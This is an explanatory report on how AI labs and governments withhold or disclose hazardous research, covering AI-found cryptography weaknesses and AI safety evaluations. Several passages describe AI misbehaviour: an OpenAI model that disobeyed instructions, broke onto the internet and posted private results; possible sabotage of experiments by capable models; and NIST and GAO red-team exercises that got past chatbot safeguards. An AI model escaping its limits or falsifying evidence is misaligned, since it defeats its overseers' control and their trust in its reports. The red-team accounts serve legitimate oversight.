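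Some people who had seen the drafts tried to calm the public. Three independent researchers told NPR anonymously that the attack was completely impractical. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a copy, wrote on November 30 that he didn't believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Other experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

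Kobeissi objects to the silence, which a company can avoid without giving up an embargo. On November 29 Anthropic could have said that it was about to publish theoretical work that threatened no system in use. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from that, since Aaronson had already written much the same. The mathematician Elliot Glazer went further and argued that the paper had not needed a confidential period. That is harder to accept, because outside experts used those two weeks to work out what the result meant. If Anthropic had posted the paper on November 16, readers would have seen its alarming title without CIRG's assessment.

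Knodel blames commentators more, and thinks everyone should have waited for the papers. She is right that most of the alarm came from guesswork. But the people who run banks and cryptocurrency exchanges couldn't know that, and some of them had to decide that weekend whether to act.

Anthropic may have had another reason to say little. It and OpenAI knew of a separate discovery that did concern cryptography in use. A company in that position can truthfully deny that one paper is dangerous, but readers are likely to assume the denial covers everything it knows. If it words the denial too narrowly to be misread, careful readers will ask what it has left out. After the papers appeared, many people did conclude that there had never been anything to worry about, and Mowshowitz points out that they were wrong.

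### December: weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On December 2, the NSA disclosed that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some encryption systems. It also issued a joint statement that day with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the US cyber defense agency. OpenAI and Anthropic explained more in their own statement on December 5. The quotations from the two government documents come from WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

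| | NSA warning, December 2 | Joint agency statement, December 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discovery | "Recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems | Recent advances in AI | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet |
| The danger | "A significant threat", together with quantum computers | Not yet an immediate and widespread threat | Not an immediate threat to the public |
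| What to do | Upgrade; adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later | Move to NIST's post-quantum standards | Move to the same standards, which don't share the weaknesses |

The three accounts are compatible, but they could leave a reader with different levels of worry. The NSA included the danger that stored data may become readable years from now. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so their wording allows for an attack that a rich government could soon use against a few targets. The companies' wording, which was about the public, also allows for this. None of them explained how much computing an attack would take, which a hospital or bank would need to know to decide how urgently to act.

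The companies disclosed in their statement that the two labs had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed in the mathematics, so a software patch could not remove them. They were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These details help defenders decide what to replace but give attackers little help in breaking anything. Officials could probably have released them on December 2 and spared people three days of wondering whether the post-quantum standards were safe.

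The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and had reported the weaknesses promptly, though outsiders can't check how promptly without the dates. Anthropic had inadvertently revealed part of the chronology on July 28, when it wrote that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found so far, so its more serious finding presumably came later.

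Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, though he saw no immediate danger. His statement shows that at least one other government takes the finding seriously, but readers had much more evidence in November, when anyone could compare the papers with CIRG's assessment. The companies could strengthen their position at no risk by publishing hashes of their unpublished reports.

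Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle quickly joined the two labs in supporting the government's call to upgrade. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, moved its upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography.

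Such announcements create an attention hazard, although a company may replace a system for several reasons. Nobody can fully avoid this hazard, because a warning is useless unless it identifies which systems to replace. The December statements were meant to give that warning despite the hazard, while keeping the harder part, the method, secret.

Secrecy also left room for hoaxes. On December 4 Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, spread a false claim that someone had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can. Such a proof would have put much of today's encryption at risk. OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny the claim publicly. His denial was harder to believe than it would have been a month earlier, because by then it was publicly known that the labs were withholding something.

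### The NSA's request

The administration's request that the labs pause their encryption work reportedly came from the NSA, before the November rumors began. The agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any such work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that the request followed a discovery other than the lattice result. The *New York Times* also reported the request. The NSA did not immediately reply when AFP asked about it for *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

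The request for a pause goes further than the NSA's voluntary review of the 1980s, under which cryptographers sent in papers they had already written. A pause would prevent the discoveries as well as the papers. It would also leave little to review, and the public would have no list of delayed or altered papers to judge the agency's use of its influence by.

The companies did not mention the request in their December 5 statement and announced no pause. They defended continued testing as the way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act. AFP concluded that they appeared to be carrying on. But they also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which is part of what the NSA reportedly wanted. IRIB News, Iran's state news service, citing the American and British newspapers, reported that OpenAI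 also told its researchers to stop work that might break cryptographic algorithms and concentrated that work in smaller units. IRIB is a weak source for an OpenAI decision, but its report would be consistent with the statement. Both companies may have refused to stop the research but agreed to confine it.

### The case for withholding the methods

The argument for secrecy is that cryptography takes years to replace, so publishing an attack method now would give attackers years to use it. A flaw in the underlying mathematics affects every correct implementation, including those in cars, payment terminals and industrial machines that nobody has updated for years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys, until the end of 2031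 to do the same for signatures, and until 2035 for the rest.

Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an adversary has a 30% chance each year of finding the weakness independently.

| Upgrade complete by | Years from December 2026 | Chance that an adversary finds it first |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027, the labs' own target | about 0.5 | 16% |
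| End of 2030, important US systems | 4 | 76% |
| End of 2035, remaining US systems | 9 | 96% |

At that rate, withholding the method would give fairly good protection to a company that upgrades in six months, but little to an agency that takes nine years. The true rate could be much lower, but the events of 2026 give no reason to assume so. Two AI-assisted groups attacked HAWK at about the same time, and OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though they did not make clear whether they had found the same ones. Secrecy therefore helps most when people use the extra time to upgrade, which is why the NSA and the companies also publicly urged them to do so.

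An upgrade also doesn't protect what an adversary has already copied. Someone who recorded a diplomat's encrypted messages in 2025 and learns the method in 2029 will be able to read them, even if the embassy has since upgraded. Withholding the method still helps because many secrets lose their value with time, but it can't help with those that stay sensitive for decades.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

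That same week, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, made the best-known argument against a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She wants researchers to disclose their findings carefully, but not to slow down. She argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in their statement and added that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

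Goldwasser therefore doesn't have to oppose withholding a dangerous method, and supporters of withholding it can still want the research to continue. The disagreement is over whether more research mainly helps the side that does it openly. If adversaries will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause gives them time to catch up. If they are far behind, each new discovery creates another secret that might leak, and a theft from one American lab could give them an attack they would not otherwise have found for years.

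The lattice papers support Goldwasser's side in one respect. The research effort that produced the attack also produced three papers that strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which engineers may need as a replacement. A pause in the summer might have prevented both the attack and these papers. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make users trust it more. Companies that sell those models have an obvious interest in the same conclusion, but he and Goldwasser based it on a tradition much older than AI, in which cryptographers come to trust a method after it survives years of public attack.

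That tradition depends on outsiders seeing the attempts, including failed ones. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, called on November 20 for AI labs to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish unsuccessful attacks, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If a model had used a million dollars' worth of computing to attack a standard and found nothing, users of that standard would want to know. Ten days later, CIRG asked labs to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the labs had spent on each. Publishing a failed attack is usually safe, although a list of the systems a lab has tested can show which ones it has stopped mentioning.

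A small team working closely with the NSA could hardly meet that request, and the December safeguards may make it harder for outsiders to do the work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening the safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers such as Saarinen, who wants powerful open models and thinks science should resist corporate and government control, are among the people most likely to notice the change. In July he used both companies' commercial models to test the claimed fast attack on HAWK. He had to ask the models to help him build the attack before he could determine that it didn't work.

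## Where screening fails in open publication and in private research

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to show their cryptography findings to outsiders. Much AI work gets no such check. Anyone can post a paper or a model online without permission, and companies never send some of their results to a journal, conference or government office.

### Posting without a reviewer

If a preprint server rejects a paper, the team can still post it on its own website or put the code on GitHub. Deleting the file later doesn't remove copies that other people have made. The same is true of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has pointed out that people can spread a model, altered versions of it and instructions for exploiting it without the developer's knowledge. If a developer withdraws a model two days after release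 because a virologist finds that it explains a dangerous step too well, 3,000 people may already have downloaded it, and a few may have posted modified copies under other names. The developer would have no way to find all the copies.

The publisher may be an AI model rather than a person. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Benchmark results are fairly harmless, but pre-publication review depends on authors submitting their drafts, and the model didn't. To prevent publication, the company would have had to control the model's internet access.

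Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, doesn't review a model card before it appears. The card is a text file that the uploader writes or leaves blank. The site automatically scans files for malicious code and leaked passwords, but it relies largely on users to report dangerous content after publication. A card that quoted a working jailbreak could stay up until somebody complained. Uploaders can require people to request access to a model, a simple form of managed access, but this is optional.

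Developers also differ greatly in what they document. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about dangerous-capability tests of their 2025 models. The table shows how many system card pages the institute cites for each subject.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research | Deception and misalignment |
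|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 65 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 1 | 2 | Not mentioned | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned, without methods | Brief description | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

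Readers of the last three cards couldn't tell whether the developers had run no tests or had run them and not published the results. Documentation was thin or absent for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, the three models here that anyone can download and that their developers therefore can't withdraw. Page counts are a crude measure, though, Google described some of its tests in a separate technical report, and all these companies have since released newer models.

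A hazard reviewer would find nothing to cut from a model card that never mentions biology, even if the model could teach users a good deal about it. Open release lets outsiders test the model as thoroughly as they like, without the developer's permission or a confidentiality agreement. But they can't start until the model is out, and by then it can't be recalled if they find a problem.

Even a willing reviewer may not be able to keep up. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub on October 6, 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Raters in *SciHazard* spent an hour and a half on each answer. At that rate, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read all the manuscripts. Probably very few could help anyone do harm, but the 2026 attacks on encryption were also mathematics, so a reviewer couldn't clear the whole batch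 based on subject alone.

### The same discovery on the same day

A company that withholds a result has to consider how soon someone else will find it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of true and false to try. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks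 toward zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

The dates below come from Fortnow, Enter.co and GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | Each company's model finds a refutation |
| 17 | OpenAI finishes checking its proof by computer |
| 26 | OpenAI publishes, and Anthropic follows within hours |
| 28 | By now, two outside researchers have posted simpler proofs |

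Encryption also depends on some problems being hard to solve, so the result needed a hazard check. Ryan Williams of MIT, whom OpenAI had asked to help organize a review, wanted to know early on whether the result affected encryption. OpenAI had checked and was reasonably confident that it didn't, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

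The algorithm is far from practical use. A rough calculation with base-2 logarithms, ignoring hidden constants, puts the fraction at 1 for 65,536 variables, so the algorithm is no better there than trying every combination. The fraction falls to one half only at 2^256 variables, a 78-digit number. Fortnow adds that the result gives no faster way to solve many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

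OpenAI spent the ten days before release mostly on making the result understandable. It called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to examine the refutation but wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification. They also asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. The day before, a panel of mathematics advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers earlier access than others, Enter.co reported.

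The panel's objection is strong for harmless mathematics, which a company could post for everyone at once. It is weaker for a dangerous result, because somebody has to read it before the public does. Even then, a professional body could choose the readers so that a company couldn't favor its friends.

The coincidence of dates matters more when a lab withholds a result. If the result had been dangerous and Anthropic had decided to hide it for a year, OpenAI, which had the same result, could have published it after ten days. A second careful lab might also withhold the result, but neither lab would know about the other unless both reported to the same point of contact. That contact would also learn something about the danger, because if two labs report the same finding within a week, an adversary may soon reach it too.

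It is hard to forecast from known cases how soon a second group will reach the same result. Others copied GPT-2 within six months, and two groups attacked HAWK within about two months of each other. But outsiders can measure the gap only when both groups have gone public. They don't see results that one company still holds alone, which makes gaps look shorter than they are. They also don't see an attack that a spy agency found years ago and never announced, which could make gaps look longer than they are. A company would be wise to plan for only weeks or months of secrecy.

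A short delay can be worthwhile even for an encryption method that takes years to replace. Ten days may be enough to identify the systems at risk, warn their owners and prepare a clear public statement, provided nobody drops hints in the meantime, as happened before the lattice papers.

Delaying publication also delays easy imitation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's release. By then they knew the hypothesis was false and had a proof to work from, which researchers had failed to find in 27 years.

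### Findings that never become drafts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has confirmed that the company holds unpublished breakthroughs. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes him as saying "We do. Of course," when a podcast host asked. He also argued that nobody should withhold a major scientific discovery. The two statements are compatible if the results are unpublished only because they haven't been checked yet. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason, or whether the company considers some of them dangerous or commercially valuable.

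Pre-publication review normally begins when someone wants to publish. If a company's managers decide early to keep a result internal, the staff may never write a paper, and conferences, journals and preprint servers will have nothing to examine. Rules tied to public funding can also miss the work if the company paid for it.

Keeping a hazardous finding inside a company doesn't make it safe. Transformer describes how employees testing a model often use versions without the usual safeguards, which an insider could use in an attack or an outsider could steal. A stolen method for making a pathogen is as dangerous as a published one in the hands of whoever receives it, and defenders may not know it exists.

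The company's internal reviewers may also have to rely on AI for their evidence. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Transformer warns that a capable enough model could quietly sabotage experiments by changing figures or hiding an inconvenient result. A reviewer could then clear a finding on false evidence, even if the summary of the experiments was honest. Transformer gives no case in which this has happened.

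Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, point out that companies will use their most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else can use them, so internal use is a major source of both benefits and risks. They see a gap in how companies and governments oversee it.

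Companies have good reasons not to send all their private research to outside reviewers. Most of it is harmless, and no outside body could read all of it. Each additional reader could also leak a finding, and a careful hazard reviewer would sometimes recommend the silence that critics complain about. But these reasons don't justify letting a company be the only judge of the few findings that could cause a catastrophe, especially when secrecy also protects its commercial lead.

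California has taken a small step toward Toh's position. Under SB 53, the largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials therefore hear about some private risks, even if the public doesn't. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the duty concerns how it uses its models, so a new attack on encryption might not appear in either document.

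The labs' conversations with the National Security Agency in the summer of 2026 covered that kind of finding, but they were voluntary. A narrow law could require developers to report any result they withhold as too dangerous to publish. The report could name the subject and leave out the method. An official could then ask for a qualified person to read the rest on the company's premises, to avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

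### What secrecy costs science and oversight

If OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their refutations private, computer scientists would have gone on building theories on a false assumption. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on the hypothesis, according to GeekWeek. That is about 30 a year since 1999, so even one year of secrecy could have led to dozens more. Fortnow cautions that the results in those papers aren't necessarily false. The papers showed what would follow if the hypothesis held, and researchers now need another reason to believe those results.

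Scientists can also lose something when a company publishes a proof but not the model that found it. Impagliazzo told AFP that people who solve a problem share how they reached the solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself, and that access to the model would be the closest substitute. Paturi said in the same interview, published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that publishing a proof doesn't give others equal access to the tools that produced it. When asked, Williams said it worried him that companies decide what to publish and when, and that they are responsible for using that power well.

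These drawbacks are easier to justify when the result is dangerous. Keeping a practical attack on bank encryption away from criminals matters more than preventing a few dozen papers from relying on a false premise. The December warning about encryption also showed that a company can reduce the harm by disclosing that a weakness exists and what people should use instead, without publishing the method. A similar notice about a false hypothesis would be less useful, because mathematicians couldn't check it and would soon start looking for the proof themselves.

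Secrecy also weakens oversight. The US framework for testing models, for example, was kept secret from Congress as well as the public. A White House spokesperson argued that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends that position. It argues that the science of AI safety is too young for officials to have much of a standard to hide, and that they mainly want an early look at what models can do in cyberattack and defense, findings they would keep private anyway. It accepts, though, that secrecy inspires little confidence, and that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

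This is a fair reason to withhold the results of a hacking test, but a poor one to withhold the rules from members of Congress, who routinely receive far more sensitive briefings. A committee could read the framework in a secure room and report whether officials were applying the same rules to every company. That would require trusting the committee, but the people judging would have had no part in running the tests.

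### A proposal to require reproducible safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) at Oxford want scientists to have a similar check on what AI developers publish about safety. They observe that machine learning researchers normally share more evidence as their claims become more important, but find the reverse for claims about the safety of advanced models. A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code and test set, while a statement that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may rest on a few paragraphs of prose.

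Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Readers need this information to interpret a score, because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory. Disclosing it would rarely help an attacker.

The proposal covers papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Authors would list each claim, state its limits and name the evidence needed to check it. They would then request one of three levels of disclosure, and reviewers could challenge the choice. The table applies the levels to the hypothetical test of 48 virology questions described earlier.

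| Level | Who can examine the questions | What the paper may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence ordinarily supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for any cuts | A strong but qualified safety claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | The score as background, without concluding that the model is below a threshold or fit for release |

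Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to claim less when they can't show their evidence, but they don't ask anyone to publish a dangerous test. They point to the Association for Computing Machinery, which already lets reviewers check proprietary material that the public never sees. The controlled level is the most useful for hazardous work. A virologist on the panel could read all 48 questions, confirm that they were hard and sign a statement about what she had checked, as STREAM also recommends.

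An outside reviewer could check more if she had the model as well as the test questions. Reading the questions would show her whether the test was any good, but she would have to run it on the model to find out whether the reported score was right. The developer would need to keep the exact version available, including any safeguards that were active during the original test. This is expensive, and a company might reasonably insist that outsiders run a version without safeguards only on the company's own computers.

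The restricted level raises a harder problem when a company considers a test too dangerous to show to anyone. Suppose the test finds that the company's model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Under the proposal, the company couldn't use the result to support a claim that the model had crossed a danger threshold. The rule treats unverified warnings and reassurances alike, although wrongly believing a warning usually does less harm than wrongly believing a reassurance. Conference organizers could let authors publish the warning if it is clearly labeled as unverified. They would still want an outside reader to check the evidence eventually, because a company can also exaggerate a danger to make its model look impressive.

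Tests for nuclear classifiers would probably end up at this level too, since few conference reviewers have clearance to read them. Anthropic could report its nuclear classifier's score, but couldn't conclude from the score alone that its protection was adequate. This seems right, since outsiders couldn't judge how hard the test was.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that NeurIPS can set conditions only for papers that researchers submit, while companies publish their system cards and risk reports themselves. A developer could send the conference a paper that reports a score without interpreting it, then announce on its own website that the model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly address this by covering claims that are likely to influence governments or buyers, whatever the authors intended, but the conference has no power over the developer's website.

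Peer-reviewed work has some influence on developers, who cite it in their system cards, and Vishwarupe and colleagues note that European regulators draw on it when they set standards. If regulators or large customers began to ask which level of disclosure supported a safety claim, a company would have a reason to use the system of disclosure levels even for documents it never submits. The system would also standardize existing arrangements. METR, for example, already reads private risk reports, and examples missing from the public version changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring.

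### A government study withheld without a stated hazard

Governments also withhold safety research, sometimes without explaining why. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days looking for weaknesses in several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the finished report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a Wired investigation.

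The targets included Meta's Llama and Synthesia's video avatar generator. Participants who wrote to Llama in languages such as Russian and Telugu got it to give information about joining terrorist groups. They also found that some risk categories in NIST's own guidance were too vague to apply. Other testers could have used both findings, and publishing the criticism of the guidance would have endangered nobody.

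Several people familiar with the report told Wired that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that political opposition to work on diversity had played a part. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and none proves why the report stayed private. In July 2025 the administration called for more testing of this kind in its AI plan.

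NIST could have justified some of the secrecy on safety grounds. A list of 139 working methods might help people misuse the systems. Meta can't fix copies of Llama that others have already downloaded, and the other companies would have needed time to fix their systems. But company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies could start work at once. NIST could have removed the exact prompts, waited a few months and published the rest. Because it gave no reason, nobody can say when the danger would be over or which parts of the report were safe to release.

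Another US agency, Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), later published more alarming results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026). In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and got past the safeguards on all four. Two platforms gave them information that could help someone plan an attack on crowded buildings, and the other two did the same for the electrical grid. Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours.

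The summary names the four products but reports their results under the labels Platforms A to D. It describes the types of target without identifying any hotel or substation, and mentions "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" without giving the wording. This tells readers that the safeguards failed without giving an attacker much help. Hiding which platform produced which plan protects the public less, since all four failed, and it spares the companies an embarrassing comparison. But it might keep someone from going straight to the product that suggested a particular kind of attack.

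GAO also had more freedom than NIST because it reports to Congress, so the president's appointees don't decide whether its work appears. An agency under the president could get some of the same protection by letting an inspector general or GAO read any safety study it wants to withhold. The reviewer could then tell the public whether the study contained dangerous details, how much of it the agency could release, and when to review it again. If NIST's report contained nothing more dangerous than a few prompts, a reviewer could have said so without printing them.
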